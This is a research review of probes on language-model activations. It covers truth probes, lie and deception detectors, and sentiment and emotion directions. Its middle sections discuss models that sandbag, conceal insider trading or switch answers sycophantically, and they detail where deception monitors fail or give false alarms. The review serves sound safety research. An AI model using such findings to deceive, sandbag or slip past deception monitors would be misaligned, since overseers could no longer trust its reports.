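The early forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports on about 1,500 probes trained on 18 datasets with LLaMA-2-13B-chat. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes kept more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probes trained directly on each test dataset. This measure can make transfer look stronger than it is, because on a two-way question where the best probe is 62% accurate, guessing also keeps more than 80% of its accuracy. The author took the results as evidence for a single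 notion of truth, but allowed that the model might have several highly correlated ones.

### Five kinds of truth and a sycophantic lie

Ying and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides by varying the kind of truth. They used five kinds, with examples such as these:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides"
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
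- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- **Ethical:** a judgement on an action, such as telling a jury the correct information

Gemini 3 Pro generated about 1,200 statements for each kind except the ethical one, made up of true claims and their false counterparts. It made some claims false by adding "not" and others by changing a number or a name, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting negation. Ying and colleagues presented these statements as a chat assistant's replies to the request "Please tell me a fact." The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

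They also built a dataset of sycophantic lies. They asked the model a multiple-choice question in science or mathematics and recorded its answer. Then they asked again, adding a biography of an expert who believed a particular answer. If the expert preferred a different answer and the model switched to it, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest case in which the same expert endorsed the model's original answer and the model repeated it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone does not distinguish the lies from the honest answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched its answer 8.5% of the time.

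Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. They also failed on a dataset in which the user asks for false statements. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best individual probe.

Ying and colleagues argue from the joint probe's success that failed transfer does not show that a model lacks a general truth direction. If the model has both a strong domain-specific signal and a weaker general one, a probe trained on one domain will rely mostly on the domain-specific one and can fail elsewhere. They propose that truth directions form a spectrum, with some working in every domain, some in several and some in only one.

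### Could the joint probe be a sum?

As Ying and colleagues acknowledge, a joint probe might instead succeed by adding up separate directions, as in the earlier two-domain toy model. A slightly larger toy model shows which experiments could distinguish the two explanations.

Suppose each domain has its own truth direction of strength 2, and noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. In one version of the model, all domains also share a truth direction of strength 0.5. All the truth directions are at right angles to each other. The table gives the AUROC, with and without the shared direction, of a difference-in-means probe trained on equal numbers of examples from each training domain.

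| Training domains | Shared direction: trained domains | Shared direction: new domain | Nothing shared: trained domains | Nothing shared: new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The first row supports the objection to inferring too much from failed transfer. A probe trained on one domain scores only 0.63 in a new one, although the shared direction alone would score 0.92 in both. The probe gives four times as much weight to its own domain's direction as to the shared one, and in a new domain that weight only adds noise. Training on more domains averages out the domain-specific directions and brings the probe closer to the shared direction.

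With ten training domains, the joint probe scores almost the same on those domains in both versions. Ying and colleagues' joint probe detects sycophantic lies after training on examples of them, which fits both versions. They say that detecting sycophancy reliably still requires such examples.

Azizian and colleagues provide a real case where adding up directions works. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as the plain sum of the seven separate probes, and both came close to the probes trained on single tasks. This shows that a joint probe can succeed without finding any direction beyond those the separate probes had already found. Azizian and colleagues also take the result as further evidence of orthogonality, because overlapping directions would interfere when added, but overlap causes interference only if the directions are opposed. If all seven probes were identical,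 their sum would point in the same direction and work equally well.

Evidence from new domains suggests that different kinds of truth at least partly share a direction. Liu and colleagues' probes became more accurate on unseen tasks as the number of training tasks increased, as expected if the tasks share a direction. Ying and colleagues' probes, each trained on a single domain, transferred across five kinds of truth, which is hard to explain if the five have nothing in common.

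Neither result requires one direction that covers everything. Adding more training tasks makes it more likely that one resembles the test task, so accuracy on new tasks could rise even if each direction served only a few related tasks. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of shared directions to their transfer and erasure results, and directions shared by three to six domains received the most weight. The case for several directions has good evidence that task-specific signals are strong and that a probe trained on one task will often fail on another. The evidence for a shared direction supports a weaker signal common to many tasks, and it does not yet extend to sycophantic lies.

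### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with the chat models made from them by further training, called post-training. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in base Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. For Llama-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. These probes had a stronger penalty on large weights than those in the main experiment, which may be why the 70B chat model's score is 0.62 here but 0.55 there. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only with the stronger penalty.

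Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and that this might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. If so, whether a probe transfers could depend on the model's training as well as on the concepts involved. But comparing only the base and chat models cannot show which part of post-training causes the change, or whether the change makes the model sycophantic. Researchers could measure transfer at several stages of post-training, or train a chat model to be less sycophantic and see whether the factual probes begin to work on its remaining lies.

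Some of the "lies" may also not be lies. When an expert disagrees, the model may change its beliefs, and a probe that tracked its current beliefs would then correctly give the switched answer and the honest one similar scores. The model did switch more often when it had been less confident in its first answer. Keeping only the confident answers, or only the correct ones, made little difference to the results. This counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, because even a confident model can defer to an expert. If the model does change its beliefs, the probe trained on sycophancy might be detecting a conflict between the expert's answer and the one the model would have given alone.

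If post-training makes a model more likely to believe experts, factual probes would do worse on the chat model even if its truth direction had not moved. To check this, a researcher could tell the model later in the conversation that the expert had withdrawn the answer, then ask the same question again. A model that had given the expert's answer without believing it should return to its original answer more often than one that had believed it.

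### Tests published since February 2026

Three later studies help narrow down what might be shared. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much transfer is possible from wording alone. It trains a classifier on the words and short phrases in the source statements, without any model activations, and applies it to the target statements. A classifier trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements was 49% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark's probes had reached 97% on the same transfer in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, so those probes must have picked up more than wording.

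The same check weakens the evidence from one of the reversals, because the words in these datasets are enough on their own to produce a reversal. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the wording classifier was 0% accurate and the probe for the 13B model was 7% accurate.

Bhandari and colleagues studied errors in models' own answers, using three models with two to three billion parameters. They suspected that ordinary probes fail to transfer because the probes learn clues such as answer length. To prevent this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the word alone indicated whether the word was right. Small neural networks trained this way on TriviaQA had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second question-answering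 dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third. They beat conventional error detectors in five of six comparisons.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models have a transferable signal of correctness. But all three datasets test factual questions, and both Orgad and Azizian had already found transfer between tasks of that kind. The new labels may also fail to stop probes from using clues such as answer length, as Bhandari and colleagues recognise. Whether a verdict is right is an XOR of the verdict and the answer's correctness, and a neural-network probe can compute an XOR. If short answers are usually correct, it could learn to accept "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones. A linear probe could not do this unless the model already encoded the combination of verdict and length. The study's linear discriminant probes did transfer in all six tests, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.70.

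Poulis and colleagues found that the layer where a truth direction appears depends on how much work it takes to check the statement. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth of sums became readable in much later layers than the truth of simple city facts. The truth of statements that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany also became readable later, although they rely on the same knowledge of geography. When the list had only two cities, and the model could check each one without really counting, truth was readable about as early as for simple facts.

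A probe can therefore fail on a harder task because the model has not finished computing the answer by the layer being probed. This is a less likely explanation for the probe failures Azizian and colleagues found, because they probed each model at its last layer and at three-quarters of its depth and got similar results at both.

### Counting fiction as truth

A researcher has to decide which statements count as true before asking how many truth directions a model has. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when that decision changes. They started with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added two kinds that are neither true nor false of the real world. Fictional statements came from well-known stories, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located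 in the Pacific Ocean". Synthetic statements were about invented things that no model should have read about, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

They first trained linear probes for 21 models to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved the fictional or synthetic statements into the "true" class, retrained the probes, and counted how many real truths the probes no longer classified as true. The median losses were below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. Prompting had much larger effects. When they put 100 synthetic statements in the prompt as things to believe, the models typically stopped accepting about half of the true city statements they had accepted before. Fictional statements had a smaller effect, with median losses of 17% to 27% for cities.

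An earlier version, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, reported that synthetic statements also moved the probes' boundary more than fictional ones. In the revised probe results, the ranking of statement types varies between subjects and the differences are small, though the prompting results are clearer.

The stability of the probes is only weak evidence that models have a fixed boundary for truth. The real truths were labelled "true" in every version of the training data, so we would expect a retrained probe to keep classifying them as true. Relabelling also leaves the model's activations unchanged. The probes' stability shows that a linear boundary can keep almost the same real truths on one side whether or not it is trained to include fiction with them.

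Probe results also depend on the subject of the statements. In a follow-up, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured how often a probe still classed a statement as believed when they combined it with other statements that the model did not reject. The median score was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. Truth-probe research uses city locations most often, so results about cities may make truth directions look more dependable than they are.

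The relabelling experiment also raises a question about what Ying and colleagues' probes share. They labelled "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, while Dies and colleagues would class it as neither true nor false. Probes trained on ordinary facts ranked the fictional statements correctly, although a probe that detected only real-world truth should have no basis for ranking one statement about Frodo above another. The probes may instead detect whether a statement is correct according to the relevant source, or whether it is a good reply to someone who has asked for a fact.

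## Probes for lying: falsehood, instruction, role or expectation

A lie probe has to classify something a speaker does, often under instruction and to a listener with expectations, so many more properties can coincide with its labels than with those of a probe that only classifies statements as true or false. This matters because researchers hope to use lie probes to monitor models for deception. A probe that actually detected role-play would raise false alarms when the model wrote fiction and could miss lies the model told outside a role.

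### Six candidates and the data that separate them

The table lists six properties that a probe might be detecting when it separates honest from dishonest replies in its source data. For each property, it shows whether a probe for that property should flag each of five kinds of reply.

| The probe detects | Honest mistake | Lie nobody asked for | True statement after "pretend you're a dishonest person" | Flat-earther character calls the Earth round | Correct but unfamiliar code |
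|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Intent to deceive | no | yes | unclear | no | no |
| An instruction to lie | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Playing a role | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| A defied expectation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| No recall of facts | yes | unclear | no | no | yes |

Honest mistakes are false but not meant to deceive, so testing a probe on them can help show whether it detects falsehood or intent to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a feature for false statements, whoever made them, would be useful to a lie detector but would not itself detect strategic deception.

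Models sometimes lie without being told to, and these lies make it possible to separate the intent to deceive from the instruction to deceive. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception were almost perfect on instructed deception, while transfer in the other direction was weaker. Because the spontaneous lies involved no instruction, the probes trained on them must have found something else that both kinds of lie share. Probes trained on instructed lies may also rely on the instruction, which would explain their weaker transfer, but a difference in noise would explain it too.

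### A probe made from two instructions

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a deception probe that later studies have used as a baseline. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the model receives each factual statement twice, as if it had written it, once after the prompt "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same prompt with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The probe learns to tell which prompt preceded a statement. Training excludes the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe learns from fragments such as "The blue whale is the", which are neither true nor false.

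This design rules out falsehood as the property the probe learned. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes capture the intent to deceive. But every deceptive training example combines that intent with an instruction and a role, so the training data give no reason to prefer intent over the other two.

The probe transferred well to replies in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging), with an AUROC above 0.96. These replies are very different from fragments about whales, so the probe had learned more than the wording of its training prompts. But it also gave false alarms on completely honest replies, and follow-up work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

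Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma 2 9B with ten deception datasets, and the probe's average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt asks the model to lie, but only 0.374 on a dataset in which pressure leads the model to contradict facts it knows. It also scored only 0.518 on sandbagging, where the prompt encourages deception too, so instructed lying alone doesn't explain these scores. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information needed to classify the examples was nearly always available.

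The wording of the two prompts seems to strongly affect what the probe detects. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts used. Prompts about lying under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked the best prompts for each dataset after seeing the results, so 0.697 is optimistic. Even so, a change of wording can turn a mild reversal into moderate success, so it would be a mistake to speak of "the deception direction".

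### False alarms on fiction and code

In 2024, a researcher examined the false alarms of a similar detector for Mistral-7B. The detector flagged requested lies and invented answers, such as a list of ingredients for a "Grinmoss Potion", but it also flagged short stories, working computer code and correct arithmetic. It did not flag the model's working when the question was how many of 10 dollars remain after spending 3, but it did when the question was about 10 "qubiots". The researcher suggested that the detector might respond whenever the model is not recalling facts.

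This explanation fits most of the false alarms, but the same evaluation contains evidence against it. The detector mostly ignored statements of opinion, which are not recalled facts either, yet it flagged the reply "I don't have personal preferences". After seeing this result, the researcher suggested that common opinions might resemble recalled facts, but a similar suggestion could explain away almost any exception. If the detector were responding to improbable text instead, that would explain the qubiots equally well.

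The researcher also retrained the detector with fiction labelled as honest. It stopped flagging fiction but still flagged code and reasoning. If a lack of recall had caused the false alarms on both fiction and code, training the detector to ignore that lack should have stopped it flagging code too. The false alarms therefore probably have more than one cause.

### The truth or the required answer

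In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements as "True" or "False", either truthfully or deceptively. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the truthful prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. They then trained linear probes on the activation just before the model replied, and the probes predicted the required answer under both prompts.

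Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this result. Ying and colleagues cite it as evidence that probes track the instructed answer instead of the truth. Long and colleagues think the model preserves the facts and that its later layers select the opposite word. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because under the deceptive prompt the required answer is "False" for every true statement and "True" for every false one. Reversing the sign of a truth probe therefore turns it into a probe for the required answer. Long and colleagues trained a new probe for each prompt, so training could give each probe whichever sign fit its data.

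A probe trained under the truthful prompt can be tested unchanged under the deceptive one. If it detects truth, it should still rank true statements above false ones, but if it detects the required answer, the ranking should reverse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a test of this kind, with allies and rivals, in which the truth probe reversed almost completely and followed the required answer. This supports Ying and colleagues' interpretation, though only for that probe.

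### When the user expects a falsehood

Ying and colleagues built a dataset to separate literal truth from what the user expects. They placed true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because this user asked for false statements, they labelled the false statements honest and the true ones lies.

A probe trained on these labels and tested on ordinary facts had an AUROC of about 0.28. A probe that detected only literal truth should have scored near 0, because true statements had the opposite label in training. A probe that detected only whether a reply met the user's expectation should have scored near 1, because someone who asks a factual question expects a true answer. The result rules out both as complete explanations. In the toy model with two features, it would mean that the probe responded to both properties, and more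 strongly to literal truth. Probes trained on ordinary facts and tested on the inverted data scored about 0.55, as if the two properties had nearly cancelled each other out.

The inverted data also show that the direction Ying and colleagues' joint probe uses cannot represent literal truth. The probe did well on all their datasets, so it must have classed false statements as honest when the user had asked for them.

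### Role-play probes that reverse on sandbagging

In August 2026, an independent researcher tested transfer between three of Apollo Research's datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging) in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.9 on new examples from their own dataset and 0.468 on the other datasets. The second average is close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models, so they usually ranked deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones.

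The agreement between the five models is weaker evidence than it seems because all five processed the same replies, written by a 70-billion-parameter model. One peculiarity of those texts could therefore reverse all five probes. The role-play data are also free conversation, while the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's activations separated honest from deceptive sandbagging almost perfectly. A model with 1 billion parameters is unlikely to be able to answer so many test questions correctly, which suggests that the probe used some clue in the text.

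The researcher mentioned format and style as possible causes but did not test them. Rewriting the sandbagging answers as free conversation would be a simple test. The reversal shows that role-play probes cannot serve as general lie detectors for these models, but we don't know what they detect instead.

A transferred probe can also miss deception that another probe detects. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on another deception dataset had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging data and restricted to 100 dimensions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie.

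### Perfect transfer from a shared template

Shared clues can also make transfer look like stronger evidence for a general representation of lying than it is. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes to separate honest answers from lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the two subjects it wasn't trained on.

However, every lie followed the same role-play template, which began "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned this difference instead of anything specific to deception. The template stayed the same when the subject changed between source and target, so a probe that detected either lying or the template would have scored perfectly. The AUROC was also at least 0.965 at every layer. This is easier to explain if the probe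 detected the prompt's wording, because a conflict with information stored in the model would take several layers to compute.

Nyoma then changed the template as well, taking the second kind of lie from a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. With a different method, which describes each activation by its similarity to 48 neutral prompts, the average AUROC between the two templates was 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 between families. The probes had therefore learned more than the words of a single template. But both templates involve a game and an instruction to deceive, so the probes could still be detecting either of those rather than lying.

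Prompt length was another problem. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match the length of the lie prompts, transfer from Qwen to Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Probes still transferred well between two other model families. The filler may affect Phi-3 strongly, as Nyoma suggests, but padding should not reverse the output of a deception probe.

Steering the model by adding the lie direction to its activations produced incoherent text that resembled fiction, with invented names such as "Harmony" for Mercury. It did not produce plausible lies about any of eight facts. Nyoma concludes that the model's deception can be read but not controlled. The result is also consistent with the direction representing fiction, although large steering vectors often make text incoherent whatever they represent.

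### Random words and characters' opinions

Labels are one source of these problems, because the researcher chooses which examples count as lies. Unsupervised methods avoid labels but face the same ambiguity. The method of Burns and colleagues starts with pairs such as x⁺, a film review followed by "positive", and x⁻, the same review followed by "negative". It looks for a probe p, with scores between 0 and 1, that minimises

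[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain scores, such as 0.5 for both versions.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that for any yes-or-no property of a question, some probe satisfies this formula perfectly. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms zero, whether the property is the review's sentiment or the presence of a random word.

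They confirmed this in DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B by ending each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. Such a probe must score "positive" above "negative" for one word and below it for the other, which makes it an XOR of the word and the label. The method first removes the average difference between the "positive" and "negative" versions, but this doesn't remove the XOR. A weak XOR direction can therefore matter a lot once the stronger direction is removed.

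In another experiment, the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. The probes seem to have detected a character's belief, although Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that the probes might only have detected whether the word attributed to Alice matched the final label.

Their next experiment helps to separate the two explanations. The prompt contained examples in which Alice classified texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer for companies, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text, so there was no word to match. Almost half of the probes found by Burns and colleagues' method still predicted her wrong answer for companies, but were accurate on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic. Word matching cannot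 explain the wrong predictions, which strengthens the case that the probes detect Alice's opinion. However, the examples also made her wrong answer a likely continuation of the prompt, so a probe for probable text would make the same predictions.

### Does role-play change what a model believes?

If a model playing a character adopted the character's beliefs, a perfect belief probe would score its false statements the same as true ones. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 historical characters, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. One false statement that Charles Darwin would probably have believed was "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They compared such statements with other falsehoods, on the same topics, that the character would have rejected.

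They built their truth probes from Marks and Tegmark's data and scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Prompting the model to play a character changed its answers but had little effect on its representation of truth. Fine-tuning it on the character's answers raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. In a model with emergent misalignment, the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly much more widely.

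The models' behaviour matched these scores. When challenged, the fine-tuned characters defended their false beliefs 14% of the time, while the misaligned model defended its falsehoods 56% of the time. This evidence doesn't depend on the probe, and it supports the view that these truth probes track something closer to the model's commitments than to its script. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the probes may partly track likelihood or coherence.

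However, the statements appeared in the user's message, so the probes did not read lies the model had produced itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 replies from three models. Each model answered each question once as a normal assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant. Someone who thinks actors do not lie when playing a role would label the same replies differently, so a probe that failed under one definition could succeed under the other.

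In these data, a probe could detect every lie just by recognising the character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both replies after the character prompt, so that only the replies differed. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, especially on this version of the data.

### New tests of the rival explanations

To find out why the probes failed, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth and a rival property have opposite labels.

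- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds a false answer more probable than a true one.
- **A character's belief:** the prompt says, for instance, that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to express that belief.
- **Compliance:** the model must answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct, and "[11]", which follows the instruction.

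Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests, and many strongly tracked compliance or likelihood. A new linear probe passed all three. Its training data combined basic facts with answers that conflicted with instructions, so it is less surprising that it passed the compliance test than that it passed the other two.

Compliance and likelihood are now the best-supported explanations for the failures of existing lie probes, because they predicted errors on data designed to expose them. The experiment with allies and rivals gives similar support to the idea that a probe can follow the required answer. The lack-of-recall explanation has not passed a test of this kind. A fair test would compare correct answers the model can recall with correct answers it has to work out, matched for probability. For the reversal between role-play and sandbagging, researchers first need a specific explanation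 to test. They could also use models with verified beliefs, as *Did you lie?* (2026) does, to avoid guessing which replies the model believes are false.

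## Sentiment directions and steering vectors across domains

A sentiment direction that separates positive film reviews from negative ones could represent at least four things: the pleasantness of the words (word valence), the writer's attitude, the verdict on the film, or the emotion the writer feels. The table shows which texts would distinguish these possibilities.

| Text | Word valence | Writer's attitude | Verdict on the film | Writer's emotion |
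|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb. I enjoyed it." | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| "It was not good." | positive | negative | negative | unclear |
| "Oh, wonderful, another sequel." | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| "My brother calls it a masterpiece. I don't." | positive | negative | negative | unclear |
| "It's a terrible film and I love it." | mixed | positive | negative | positive |
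| "A superb film that left me miserable." | mixed | positive | positive | negative |
| "Superb acting, dreadful plot." | mixed | mixed | mixed | unclear |

Negation, sarcasm and quoted opinions can make the valence of a review's words differ from the writer's attitude. People usually like the films they consider good, so separating the writer's attitude from their verdict on the film's quality requires other cases, such as a reviewer who loves a film they consider terrible. Mixed reviews test whether a single score can describe the text at all.

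### A direction learned from film adjectives

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small and in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used templated reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" and read the activations at the adjective. Besides difference in means and logistic regression, they tried three other methods:

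- **K-means** splits the activations into two clusters without using labels, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's.
- **Principal component analysis** finds the direction along which the activations vary most.
- **Distributed alignment search** finds the direction that most changes the model's output when the researcher swaps the activations' components along it between a positive and a negative prompt.

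In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and below 0.03 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues interpreted them as noisy versions of a single direction. This agreement is little evidence of which concept the direction represents, because all five methods used the same adjectives, and all four candidate concepts fit those adjectives equally well.

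They then tested transfer to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews with human labels. In Pythia-1.4b, they swapped the component along each direction between a positive and a negative text, and counted how often the model's prediction flipped. The table gives each method's result at its best layer.

| Method | Templates with new adjectives | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
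| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 54% |
| Logistic regression | 86% | 17% |
| Difference in means | 82% | 17% |
| K-means | 73% | 15% |
| Principal component analysis | 73% | 12% |
| Random direction | 0% | 1% |

Every method did much better than a random direction on real reviews, but only the method trained to change the model's output reversed more than a fifth of the sentiment classifications. Directions from layers near the middle of the model transferred best.

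To measure how much the model relies on the sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues removed it from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8b. They used reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy. Some of the remaining above-chance accuracy may depend on other directions.

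Removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, almost half of the full effect. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have gathered it there from the preceding words. In stories about characters who love or hate parties, the full stop after the phrase stating that preference mattered more when irrelevant text followed it. With 22 irrelevant tokens, changing the full stop's activation affected the answer more than changing the phrase's activations. A sentiment probe that reads only the adjectives could therefore miss information the model uses.

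#### What the tests leave tied

Tigges and colleagues tested negation in GPT-2 small on 27 examples, including "Don't doubt it". Between layers 1 and 10, the sentiment score at the negated word flipped between positive and negative in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. The early score roughly reflected the word's own valence, while the later score depended on context. This resembles the change across layers for negated city statements, but 27 examples in one small model are limited evidence.

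The test is evidence against the direction representing only word valence in the later layers, but it doesn't distinguish between attitude, verdict and emotion. The sentiment stored at commas doesn't distinguish between them either, and could even be a running total of word valence. Real reviews contain some sarcasm and quoted opinions, but the overall scores don't show how well the direction worked on them. Tigges and colleagues wondered whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component shared by several task-specific ones.

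Negation also has its own direction. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) extracted it in one language and used it to add or remove "not" when models translated from other languages. If unfavourable reviews contain more negations than favourable ones, a sentiment probe could pick up part of this direction too.

### From sentiment to emotions

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, found that a direction derived from stories about emotions also separates positive from negative film reviews. They wrote one short story for each of nine emotion categories and generated 50 paraphrases of each. They then averaged Qwen3-4B's activations for each story and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. This direction, found without any review labels, had an AUROC of 0.832 on the two-class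 version of the same film-review dataset, compared with 0.837 for logistic regression trained on 5,000 labelled examples. Emotion and verdict must therefore have something in common inside the model, though word valence could explain part of the result, since sad stories and bad reviews both contain unpleasant words.

The same recipe yielded no clear valence direction in three small, older models, including a Pythia model. This is weak evidence that such models lack one, because Tigges and colleagues had already found a usable sentiment direction in the Pythia family using film adjectives.

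*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of sentiment a single direction captures. The researchers wrote good and bad versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between the representations of good and bad versions pointed in almost the same direction for new events as for training events, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975.

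For an individual pair of texts, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 57 to 65 degrees between the pair's difference and the shared direction. Averaging many pairs cancels what is particular to each one, so the average can be very stable even when individual pairs differ greatly from it.

Some of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. Du and colleagues removed the sentiment component from tone directions and could still use them to make Llama's sentences more formal or casual. The sentences kept the requested good or bad outcome in 98.7% of cases. A sentiment vector made from reviews in one tone could therefore carry some of that tone into a new setting.

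#### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of emotions in a large commercial model. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed from the resulting vectors the directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

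The main axis of variation among the 171 vectors ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. It correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness but accounted for only 26% of the variation. A sentiment direction like the one Tigges and colleagues found may correspond to this axis. If so, it would miss much of what distinguishes fear from sadness.

In one of their tests, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol and feeling great, and only the number of milligrams changes. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for a dangerous dose than for a safe one. Neither the valence of the words nor the user's own emotion can explain this difference, because both are positive at either dose. The vector therefore seems to reflect how the model assesses the situation.

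Negation had reversed GPT-2's sentiment score, but it affected emotion vectors differently. In early layers, an emotion's vector was similarly active for "feeling" and "not feeling" that emotion, but in late layers its activity for the negated version fell to near zero. We should expect this if emotion vectors respond to particular emotions, since someone who isn't sad isn't necessarily happy.

Emotion vectors also depend on whose emotion they represent. In dialogues where the two speakers had different emotions, the vectors for the present speaker's emotion were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker's. If these vectors are differences between means, like the story-based ones, the abstraction score is close to 0, and a probe for one speaker's emotion should do about as well as chance on the other's. The model could still represent both emotions. Quoted opinions in reviews could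 cause the same transfer failure.

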